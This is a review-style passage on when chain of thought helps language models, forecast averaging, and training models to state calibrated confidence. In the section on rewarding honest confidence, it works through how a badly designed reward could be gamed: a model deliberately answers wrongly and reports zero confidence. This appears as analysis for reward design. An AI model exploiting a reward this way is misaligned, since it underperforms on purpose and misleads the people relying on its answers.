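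These models had their thinking modes turned off, and one of the two prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning. The experiment is therefore closer to averaging first answers than to averaging answers from long chains of thought, which could vary more. Averaging can also help more when the answers share less of their error. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, it cut the error of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, by 21.7%, although the median reduction across models was still only 2.1%. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite an earlier study by Chuang and colleagues, which took the median of 30 reasoning paths on these questions and reported large gains for weak models but none for the strongest.

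### Averaging repeated forecasts

The averaging formula for human judgments implies that the Brier score of an average of probability forecasts can't be worse than the forecasts' average Brier score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses this guarantee to justify averaging five runs of a forecasting system on each question. The five forecasts sometimes differ considerably because the system makes different searches each time. Running it again is more like asking a person to reconsider a question after reading something new than asking them to guess again. Averaging these runs should therefore help more than averaging five chains of thought based on the same information.

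We can't tell from the guarantee how large the gain will be. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, argue that a second forecast from the same model adds little because it closely follows the first. They tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament, such as whether Greenland would announce a date for an independence referendum. Four leading models and a version of GPT-OSS-120B with extra training in forecasting each made three forecasts per question, using the same background research. The researchers then scored the average of every permitted set of five forecasts.

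The best team used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. It beat the teams that used three forecasts from one model, the most the rules allowed. That result is more informative than the paper's stated finding that the best team never takes all its forecasts from one model, because the limit prevented any team from doing so.

A separate analysis compared averaging three forecasts from one model with mixing forecasts from different models. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7 points. Its forecasts differed more from theirs, so averaging could cancel out more of their errors, but it was also a good forecaster by itself.

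Aitchison and colleagues don't report how strongly repeated forecasts from one model correlate, or how much averaging three of them improves on a single forecast. They also chose the best team on the same 113 questions that they used to score it, and they give no margins of error. Their results support using different models, but don't show how much repeated chains of thought from one model help.

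### What lower correlation buys

Averaging answers from different models can help more because their errors are less alike. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, compared with 0.906 for answers from the same model. Thirty answers are equivalent to 1.65 uncorrelated ones at the lower correlation, compared with 1.10 at the higher. A team that mixed five similarly accurate models had an error 6.6% lower than the average error of the five single-model teams. But it was not significantly better than the best of those teams, so someone who knows which model is best may gain nothing from adding the others.

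Different models often make the same mistakes too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of different models, so three of them are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

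Choosing or weighting the models in a crowd can work better than counting every model equally. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, fitted weights for 15 models on 160 prediction-market questions. On 94 later questions, the weighted combination had a better Brier score than any single model or simple average. Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse by Reasoning*, grouped 25 models by how similarly they reasoned and took one typical model from each of three groups. These three beat a vote of all 25 on two sets of forecasting questions. Choosing models to be as different as possible did not consistently help, since a model can differ from the others because it is wrong more often.

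### Several estimates in one reply

Asking a model for several estimates in a single reply takes less compute than having it write several full chains of thought. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this approach in a series of experiments. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol had to say how likely it was that a keen hiker and birdwatcher both drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked for one number. When asked in a separate call for five estimates with weights, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The five estimates were centred on the model's single answer, so averaging them barely changed it.

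The most useful experiment compared four prompts in four models. Some problems gave a base rate, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate and asked for the resulting probability. For example, if 10% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people, then half of those who test positive have the condition. Other problems described two groups by either their successes or their failures and asked for the overall chance of success, which should be the same under both descriptions. The table shows average errors in percentage points, and its last row shows the difference between answers to the two descriptions.

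| | One estimate | Worked arithmetic, then one estimate | Several estimates | Several weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate problems | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Success-or-failure problems | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Gap between descriptions | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three figures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. These increases are relative to lists without weights, so they don't show that several estimates are always worse than one. Compared with a single direct estimate, the weighted list was 5.46 points worse on base-rate problems but 5.76 points better on the success-or-failure problems.

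The weighted averaging itself did almost no harm. When Jhang ignored the weights in the weighted lists and took plain averages, the figures changed by less than 0.07 points. The request for weights must therefore have changed the models' estimates, though Jhang did not measure why.

An earlier experiment in the series, with six model configurations, also found no general benefit. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in some direction, and only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as worth caring about. In that test, GPT-OSS-120B was told that an event had happened and then had to give its probability. Its answers were about 10 points further below 100% when it gave five estimates than when it gave one. Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers moved about 4 points in the opposite direction. Listing several estimates can easily do harm here, because any estimate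 other than 100% must be lower and pulls the average down.

Five estimates in one reply also depend on one another, just as an answer depends on its chain of thought, because the model writes each estimate with the earlier ones in its context. People in Herzog and Hertwig's experiments also saw their first estimate, but they had to assume it was wrong and look for reasons why, whereas Jhang's models only had to produce more numbers. When the prompt instead asked the models to work through the arithmetic, their errors nearly disappeared, because these problems have a method that leads to the right answer.

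## On which questions does thinking improve on a model's first answer?

The arithmetic problems in Jhang's experiments supplied every number the model needed. On questions like these, a chain of thought helps by adding computation. It can also add evidence, for example when the model recalls a relevant fact or runs a search. When it adds neither, the deliberated answer should be about as good as the first one, or worse if the model starts giving more weight to irrelevant details.

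### Forecasts that thinking rarely changes

Sarfati and colleagues compared forced and deliberated answers from Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model with extra training in forecasting. The questions have short answers, such as the name of the court where a rapper charged with a terror offence will first appear, and most prompts include several news articles. The researchers used 302 test questions similar to the training questions and two less similar sets of Al Jazeera questions. They collected ten forced and ten deliberated answers to each question.

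The forced answer matched the most common deliberated answer on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in the two Al Jazeera sets. Thinking raised accuracy by 1.9 points on the test questions and by less on the Al Jazeera sets.

When the forced answer was wrong, thinking led the forecasting model to the right answer 4% of the time and back to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. People in Bago and De Neys's experiments corrected more of their wrong first answers, 15% on base-rate problems and 11% on syllogisms. But those problems had only two options, so anyone who changed a wrong answer got the right one. The model changed its wrong answers more often, 28% of the time, but six in seven of those changes led to another wrong answer.

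The model mostly seems to have lacked the knowledge to do better. Sarfati and colleagues also read the most probable candidate answers from a single forced pass. When the top candidate was wrong, the right answer was usually not among the candidates. On two thirds of questions, thinking raised the probability of the candidate that was already in the lead.

Reasoning models can correct many errors when they have a way of finding them. On *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which tests whether models correct errors in their own output, Qwen3-14B had an average accuracy of 12% without thinking and 84% with it. Adding the word "Wait" with thinking off raised accuracy to 87%. A model can find a mistake in a calculation by redoing it, but it can't check a forecast against an event that hasn't happened.

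### Why the forecaster's confidence hardly moves

The forecasting model's stated confidence was almost the same with and without reasoning. Across questions, the rank correlation between its average confidence in the two conditions was 0.90 on the test set and 0.87 and 0.78 on the Al Jazeera sets, and reasoning did not systematically raise or lower confidence. Thinking therefore narrowed the overconfidence gap on the test questions only by about as much as it raised accuracy, roughly 2 points. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, confidence changed during the chain of thought.

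This may be partly because the forecaster's answers mostly stayed the same. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the Cleisthenes example confidence rose and fell even though the answer never changed.

The model's training may also matter. In the forecasting prompt, the model is told that its reward will depend on a version of the Brier score. If the model was trained with such a reward, it could have learned to use the question and the articles to estimate its chance of being right. The question and the articles are the same with or without a chain of thought.

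Results from the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version fit this explanation. When Sarfati and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, agreement between the model's answers to the same question fell from 66% to 30%, but its mean confidence stayed near 50%. (Its accuracy was about 37%, so it was overconfident throughout.) Its confidence apparently depended much more on the question than on the content of a particular chain of thought.

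The chain also seems to have produced little new information about whether the answer was right. A probe of the smaller model's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.76, and a probe of its activations late in the chain did no better. While thinking about a trivia question, a model may recall facts that change how likely its answer looks, but on these forecasts most of the useful evidence was already in the prompt.

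### Answer, think or look something up

Sarfati and colleagues propose using the forced pass to decide what to do with each question. They measure how widely it spreads probability over the candidate answers, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where pᵢ is the probability of candidate i. H is 0 when one answer has all the probability, 0.69 when two answers have half each, and 2.08 when eight answers are equally likely. They divided the test questions into thirds by H:

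| Spread of the forced answer | Accuracy of forced answers | Accuracy after thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

The researchers propose that a model commit to its first answer when the spread is low, think when it is in the middle, and fetch more evidence when it is high. They argue that thinking barely helps on high-spread questions because the model lacks the evidence to answer them. The articles in the prompt contained the right answer for 5% of these questions, compared with 16% of low-spread ones.

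The table supports this rule less well than the researchers suggest. Thinking raised accuracy by 4 points in both the high-spread and middle thirds, and by 2 points in the low-spread third. Each third has about 100 questions, so that difference is only about two questions. The three gains average 3.3 points, more than the 1.9 reported for the whole test set, so the two figures may come from slightly different scoring.

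The case for fetching evidence is stronger than the case for more thinking. The smaller model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when an article in the prompt contained the answer, and on 26% to 33% when none did. Questions whose answers are already in the news may be easier in other ways too, but no amount of thinking produced a difference that large. The researchers didn't test the retrieval step itself.

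They tested the choice between committing and thinking by training a simple classifier on four signals from the forced pass: entropy, the probability of the top answer, its lead over the second, and the number of distinct answers. When the classifier's score was above a fixed cutoff, the model answered at once. This cut generated tokens by 30% to 47% and kept accuracy within about one point of always thinking.

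That is a weak test because thinking added only 1.9 points, so skipping it on a random 40% of the test questions would lose about 0.8 points on average. The classifier did better than random skipping, but a model that gains a lot from thinking would provide a more demanding test.

It also did better than a rule based on the model's stated confidence. Confidence is a poor guide here because the gain also depends on how often thinking corrects wrong answers and how often it makes right ones wrong. Suppose a first answer has a one-in-three chance of being right. If thinking corrects 20% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong, the expected gain is 11.7 percentage points. If those rates are 4% and 1%, the expected gain is 2.3 points. Sarfati and colleagues observe that stated confidence tracks how hard a question is, not whether reasoning would change the answer.

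### Confidence before and after solving a problem

Working through a problem can also help a model judge whether its answer is right. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked seven models to estimate their chance of solving a problem, had them solve it, and then asked them how likely their answer was to be right. The problems came from nine datasets covering factual recall, logic and mathematics. Both estimates concern the same answer, as in Finlay and colleagues' design.

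Kale reports that the second estimate was usually better and that the largest improvement was in mathematics. The table gives AUROC before and after solving, with a simple average for the five open models.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Five open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.66 |
| Logic | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.55 → 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.79 | 0.59 → 0.62 |

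The large gain in mathematics comes almost entirely from Claude, whose first estimates there were no better than chance. Without Claude, AUROC rose by an average of 0.03 in mathematics and 0.05 in factual recall. Claude got worse at ranking its answers to logic problems, and an earlier experiment with the same model found the same decline. ECE fell for all seven models in both mathematics and logic, but only by about 0.05 on average.

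So the results support a modest general benefit from having a model solve a problem before it estimates its chances of being right, and only weakly support a special benefit in mathematics. The size of the calibration errors also depends on how Kale chose the questions, because neither right nor wrong answers could make up more than 65% of each sample. A model's ECE on an ordinary mix of questions could be quite different.

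Kale also trained probes on the five open models' activations to predict whether each model's answer was right. Probes trained on activations from after the answer had a higher AUROC than those trained on activations from before it. The difference was 0.06 in factual recall, 0.09 in logic and only 0.03 in mathematics, which is another reason to doubt that mathematics is special.

The "distillation" in the title is an attempt to get the later estimate before the model answers. First, a probe learns to predict correctness from activations after the answer. Then a second predictor, which sees only activations from before the answer, learns to reproduce the probe's estimates. By the reported averages, the second predictor recovered 58% of the gain in AUROC for factual recall, 72% for logic and 53% for mathematics. (Kale gives 66%, 58% and 32%, possibly from averaging over models in a different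 way.) A good part of the information about correctness in a model's activations after it answers can therefore be predicted from the question, with less than half the computation needed to produce the answer first.

### Questions that need working out

Before reasoning models became common, Sprague and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting helped mainly with mathematical and symbolic tasks and made little difference on most other benchmarks (cited in *Free Energy Heuristics*, 2026). Models from late 2026 show a similar pattern, even on questions that most people find easy.

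In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 136 groups of four closely related questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answers every question four times, and the main score is the share of groups in which all 16 answers are right. This magnifies differences in the accuracy of single answers. If every answer had an independent 95% chance of being right, the score would be 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. At 98% it would be 72%.

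The table shows how many points the score rose on average between low effort and the highest effort tested.

| Task | Groups of questions | Gain from more thinking (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 2 | 29.7 |
| Following strict constraints | 13 | 28.5 |
| Reordering or editing strings | 6 | 26.0 |
| Basic arithmetic | 3 | 19.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 17 | 13.1 |
| Reading text in images | 11 | 5.7 |
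| Counting objects in images | 12 | 1.9 |

The figure for logical deduction comes from only eight questions, but the contrast between following constraints and counting objects is based on about 50 questions of each type. A model can check a sentence against a list of constraints or reverse a string one letter at a time, and it can record the steps in a chain of thought.

A little thinking can bring most of the benefit. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 55% of the questions correctly with no thinking, 81% at low effort and 84% at high effort. The gain also depends on what counts as a first answer. On one set of competition-style mathematics questions, *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) found that forced answers were right 17.7% of the time and answers after a chain of thought 46.9%. When the researchers requested an answer without forcing it and the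 model wrote a long reply, it was right 38.0% of the time, so thinking added 29 points over a forced answer and 9 over a requested one.

Thinking helps less on tasks that models already do well. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on letters, such as recognising palindromes. Thinking lowered the score of Qwen3.6-27B and made almost no difference for Gemma 4 31B, which was already close to the maximum on four of the tasks.

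### When the missing ingredient is evidence

Thinking helped least on visual questions in Kelly and colleagues' tests. At low effort, Gemini 4 Argon's reported thinking-token count was zero. More effort raised its score on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 47.8% to 87.0% but left its score on visual tasks unchanged at about 67%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's visual score fell from 62.1% to 47.9% with more effort, although some of that fall could be chance because there were only 51 groups of questions.

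Thinking helped at least one model on visual tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 14.9% with no thinking, 30.5% at low effort and 29.2% at high effort. A short chain of thought may help a model go through an image in order, but a longer one can't correct a detail the model has misread. Perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers.

*Lost in Perception* (2026) tested this more directly by giving five models accurate descriptions of the images in physics and geometry problems. With the descriptions, the models solved a substantial share of the problems they had previously failed. They had misread the images in those problems but could do the reasoning. They still failed some other problems, so reasoning was a limit too.

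In Kelly and colleagues' tests, people had the opposite difficulties from models and were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on logical deduction. The amount of thought a question would take a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a model should think about it.

A small overall effect can also hide many changed answers. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), a short chain of thought changed between 7% and 33% of a model's 2,850 answers to questions about spatial relations in images. One model, Molmo-7B-D, lost 421 right answers and gained 373, so its accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. A way to predict which answers thinking will correct would be valuable, but average accuracy doesn't provide one.

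When a model can use tools, it sometimes thinks instead of collecting the evidence it should. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where an agent got a question right without thinking and wrong with it. In one, the agent did a calculation in its chain of thought and never ran the code tool that would have given the right result. In another, it rewrote a neutral search query to look for support for what it already believed. In a third, it decided that it couldn't access an online document and never tried to open it. These selected examples don't show how often this happens, but they do show that a search tool only helps if the model's reasoning leads it to use the tool well.

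### Simple questions with distractions

In 2024, Liu and colleagues looked for tasks on which a chain of thought makes models perform worse, starting with tasks on which deliberation makes people perform worse. Later researchers have mostly based their tests on models' own errors.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, added irrelevant material to very simple counting questions. A typical prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds statements about probabilities, and then asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right without thinking, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the irrelevant material was Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

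These questions need almost no computation, and the first answer already uses all the relevant evidence. In their chains of thought, models tried to find a use for everything in the prompt. They also reacted to familiar wording. One prompt says that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but some models recognised the birthday problem and started on its complicated solution.

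The largest reported fall, DeepSeek-R1's drop from 70% to 30% accuracy with five distractions, is weaker evidence because it compares the shortest and longest of five replies that the model wrote to each question without a set budget. The model may have reasoned for longer because it was already confused. When Gema and colleagues set the budget, the drop did not appear. The same problem affects their logic-grid puzzles, where longer replies were less accurate in the unbudgeted comparison but larger budgets had mixed effects. It may also affect the common claim that accuracy rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then falls, which *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) repeats in its survey.

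In another of their tests, adding examples to the prompt removed the harm from longer reasoning. Models predicted students' grades from details such as how long they studied and slept. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. But when the prompt included 16 other students with their grades, the predictions stayed closely tied to study time at every reasoning budget. Without these examples to check its ideas against, the model apparently reasoned its way to plausible but wrong ones.

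However, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic datasets, including one with irrelevant details, and OpenAI's o3 did better with more reasoning on the questions with Python code.

### Reading "some" and "or" too literally

Thinking can also change how a model understands a question. When someone says that some students passed, listeners usually infer that not all of them did. Linguists call this an implicature, something a speaker suggests without stating it. Logically, the statement is still true if every student passed.

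*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 open reasoning models and seven closed ones on such sentences. Most comparisons used the same weights with and without thinking. Thinking made the reading of "some" or "or" significantly more literal in 30 of the 40 open models. In Qwen3-32B, it lowered the share of answers with the everyday reading of "some" by 51 percentage points. In GPT-5, that share fell by 21 points between minimal and high reasoning effort.

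Forcing models to answer at different points in the chain of thought shows when their reading changes. Qwen3-8B gave the everyday reading of "some" 36% of the time with an empty chain, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% at the end. With further thinking, the model seems to have started checking what the words strictly imply. Qwen3-32B showed the later fall but not the early rise.

People seem to need time to reach the "some but not all" reading that models lose by thinking. Adults who reject the sentence "Some elephants are mammals", because all elephants are, take longer to answer than those who accept it. Adults also reject it less often under time pressure or a memory load. Not all researchers accept this evidence.

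The literal reading is correct in a logic exercise but usually wrong in conversation. A user who says that some of the tests failed probably means that not all of them did.

Thinking improved other inferences. If someone is asked whether they left fingerprints and answers "I wore gloves", the listener has to work out from the situation that this means no. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers and by 10.7 points on figurative language. So even in everyday speech, thinking helps when the meaning depends on the context but hurts when a strict check of the words overrides an interpretation the model had already reached.

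Some models were exceptions too. Four of the open models read these words less literally after thinking, and both versions of DeepSeek-V4 did so for the word "some". The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on whether it had to choose between yes and no or among three answers.

*BrainBench* (2026) found similarly mixed results on trick questions. Extended thinking helped models reconsider an overly literal first reading of a social situation, but on questions about everyday physics or the scope of a word, it sometimes led them away from a correct first answer. On questions about what other people believe, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often when they deliberated longer. Limiting the number of thinking tokens also reduced the failures. This is better evidence that the length itself did harm than the correlation alone, which could arise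 only because hard questions produce long chains. Models also tended to start from the answer options and look for a justification, and they did better when they had to reach a conclusion before matching it to an option.

### Stopping while the answer is still right

Stopping a chain of thought early could help if the model reaches a better answer before a worse one. Kou and colleagues tried this by taking the answer after 128 tokens whenever a question asked what a speaker meant by "some" or "or". On questions about whether a sentence with one of these words was an adequate description, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 1.2% to 20.5%, and a same-sized DeepSeek model's from 2.2% to 8.1%. Over all the questions, the method gained 1.4 points, less than the 2.3 gained by adding an instruction to the prompt.

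The method also depends on recognising these questions in advance. Sentences that contain "some" or "or" are easy to find, but there is no comparable sign that a model will get a forecast or a mathematics problem wrong.

Counting the chains that were right early but wrong at the end can make early stopping look more promising than it is. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) points out that this count depends on how often researchers force an answer along the chain. More checks give a model more chances to be briefly right. Kou and colleagues found that 67% of Qwen3-8B's chains about "some" gave the everyday reading at one or more of up to eight checks but the literal reading at the end. The share giving the everyday reading at any single check was lower.

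An early answer can also reflect an error that the model might correct if it kept reasoning. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, researchers inserted a false correction into mathematical reasoning that had already reached the right answer. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, the model was right only 32% of the time and gave the inserted wrong number 64% of the time. The researchers conclude that the right decision at that point is to let the model keep reasoning.

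## Can a model be trained to be calibrated both before and after it thinks?

Several groups have trained models to state well-calibrated confidence after thinking, at least in the subject used for training. Calibrating confidence before thinking is harder. Finlay and colleagues trained the same models to state their confidence both before and after thinking. In mathematics, the early estimates of their 7-billion-parameter model were about right on average. But the early estimates of their 30-billion-parameter model were about 90% in every subject, even for questions about obscure facts, of which it answered only 5% correctly.

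### What rewarding right answers does to confidence

RLVR gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is therefore p, whether the model states a confidence of p or 100%.

In practice, confidence often rises. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics, in its no-thinking mode, raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Papers that measured stated confidence before and after similar training include *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The last column of the table is the sum of accuracy and ECE,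 which equals the mean confidence if a model is overconfident at every confidence level.

| Study and test questions | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, same kind as in training | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 93% → 100% |
| Damani and colleagues, six other sets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 93% → 100% |
| Finlay and colleagues, mathematics (7B) | 76.1% → 78.9% | 0.208 → 0.211 | 97% → 100% |
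| Wang and colleagues, eight sets outside mathematics | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.469 → 0.515 | 92% → 95% |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.472 → 0.199 | 91% → 91% |

In the first three rows, the trained models stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer, so their confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). The second row is the clearest evidence of harm, because accuracy hardly changed. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of training improved calibration, because accuracy rose by 27 points while confidence didn't change. The reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so any rise in confidence is a side effect of other changes and can easily differ between models.

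Overall calibration also improved in Ma and colleagues' experiment, where the ECE of the model's token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248 as accuracy rose by 11 points. Their evidence for growing overconfidence is that a measure covering only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. As they define it, this measure is part of ECE and can't exceed it, but both reported values do. They probably averaged over only the answers in those bins, in which case the overconfident answers became more overconfident but not necessarily more common.

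These results seem to conflict with those of Zeng and colleagues, who found that models trained with reinforcement learning were better calibrated on reasoning problems. Chain-of-thought length may explain some of the difference. After RLVR, Damani and colleagues' model wrote an average of 92 tokens per question, too few to consider many alternatives or backtrack much, which seem to lower confidence in longer chains.

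### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that confidence matters. Their model thinks, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and then states a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it receives

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

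The average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p, the chance of being right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. Because p² rises with p, a model that states its true chance of being right still earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Without the correctness term, the reward would measure only calibration and would be easy to exploit. A model that accurately reported its probability p of being correct would get an expected reward of −p(1 − p), or −0.24 when p is 60%. A model that deliberately gave a wrong answer and reported zero confidence would get 0, the maximum.

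The logarithmic score, another standard way to reward honest probabilities, has this problem even with the correctness term. It penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so an honest model expects

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would again score better by giving a surely wrong answer and stating zero confidence. The same is true whenever its answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving correctness more weight lowers that threshold but never removes it, because the expected penalty always outweighs the expected gain for answers that are very unlikely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that the squared error avoids this problem, as do other bounded scores if correctness has enough weight.

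Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 trivia questions with supporting paragraphs, some of which were removed so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for RLVR, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, compared with 0.37. In a separate run on mathematics, accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for RLVR, and ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26.

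On the trivia questions, much of the improvement came from learning the right average confidence. A constant confidence of 62% would have given a Brier score of 0.235, and the trained model scored 0.21. Its AUROC of 0.69 shows that it had also learned something about which answers were wrong.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long. Asking the RLVR model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

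*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to several answers within one chain of thought, each with its own confidence. On medical cases, the model's three diagnoses included an average of 0.77 correct ones, against 0.65 for three separate replies from a model trained to give one answer. But its top diagnosis was right less often, 43% of the time against 55%.

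### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration pull a model in opposite directions. They define a model's confidence on a question as an average over all the replies it might write. Right replies tend to carry more confidence than wrong ones, so making them more likely raises the average. An overconfident model needs a lower average. In their proof, the alignment between the two directions of training is

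$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\,\text{confidence}} \times \text{Cov}(\text{correctness}, \text{confidence})$$

where ℓ is the calibration loss. When a model is overconfident, the loss grows with confidence, so the product is negative.

But this calculation treats accuracy as fixed. Suppose right replies carry a confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8. If training turns 10% of all replies from wrong to right, mean confidence rises by 1 percentage point and accuracy by 10, so the overconfidence gap shrinks by 9 points. Making right replies more likely can't raise mean confidence by more than it raises accuracy, because confidence is always between 0 and 1. The proof therefore doesn't show that becoming more accurate makes an overconfident model worse calibrated.

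Damani and colleagues' reward could still lower accuracy somewhat for another reason. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q², a difference of 2q. At 10% confidence, the difference is only 0.2, compared with 1 under RLVR, so the model has little incentive to improve on the questions it finds hardest. Many training methods rescale the rewards for each question, which partly offsets this.

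Most measured losses in accuracy are small on questions like those in training. On such questions, Damani and colleagues' method lowered accuracy by less than a point in their own tests, by 0.3 and 0.7 points in Finlay and colleagues' mathematics tests, and by 2.4 points in Fan and colleagues'. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics tests, it raised accuracy by about a point. Ma and colleagues measured 56.5% accuracy with this method and 60.4% with RLVR, but the RLVR model's accuracy was 57.4% when they also asked it to state a confidence.

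Their remedy separates the two kinds of training. The model writes its reasoning and answer in one block and its confidence in another. Updates to the first block depend on whether the answer is correct, and updates to the second depend on how closely the confidence matches a target. The target combines the correctness of that answer with the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same question. With this method, Qwen3-8B reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 57.3% and 0.258 without the separation.

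One weakness is that the confidence reward uses absolute error instead of squared error. Suppose a model solves a question 70% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. Stating 0.85 every time gives the smallest average absolute error, although the true chance is 0.70. With squared error, the best choice would be 0.70.

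This may partly explain why the method did worse when Fan and colleagues repeated it with three random seeds. Its ECE in mathematics was 0.217, no better than RLVR's 0.199, though its AUROC was higher (0.848 against 0.775). A simplified version with squared error did much better in Finlay and colleagues' comparison, with an ECE of 0.059 for the 7B model.

### Solvability and correctness

Before thinking, a model can only estimate solvability, the chance that it will solve the question. After thinking, it can estimate correctness, the chance that this particular answer is right. With x for the question, z for the chain of thought and y for the answer, these are

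$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c=1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c=1 \mid x, z, y)$$

Both concern the deliberated answer. The estimate before thinking isn't the model's confidence in the answer it would give at once.

Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, trains the estimates made before and after thinking towards separate targets. The model attempts every training question 32 times. If 24 attempts succeed, the target before thinking is 24/32 = 0.75 for all 32 attempts. The target after thinking is 1 for the 24 successful attempts and 0 for the other eight.

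For the estimate before thinking, the choice of target mainly affects noise. Training towards each attempt's own result would also lead to 0.75 in the long run, because 0.75 minimises the average squared error. The choice matters more after thinking, because if the target were 0.75 in every attempt, training would not reward a model for lowering its confidence when it detected a mistake in its working.

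Mixed targets like Ma and colleagues' have this drawback in part. Fan and colleagues derive how far such a target pulls confidence from correctness towards solvability. With eight attempts, equal weights and squared error, the best confidence is

$$0.5625\,p_{\text{after}} + 0.4375\,p_{\text{before}}$$

If a model solves a question half the time and this answer has a 90% chance of being right, the mixed target trains it to state 72.5% confidence. Researchers accept this bias because the mixed target is less noisy.

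The two estimates also constrain each other. Averaged over all the chains of thought that a model might write for a question, the chance that the answer is right is just the chance of solving the question:

$$p_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[p_{\text{after}} \mid x\bigr]$$

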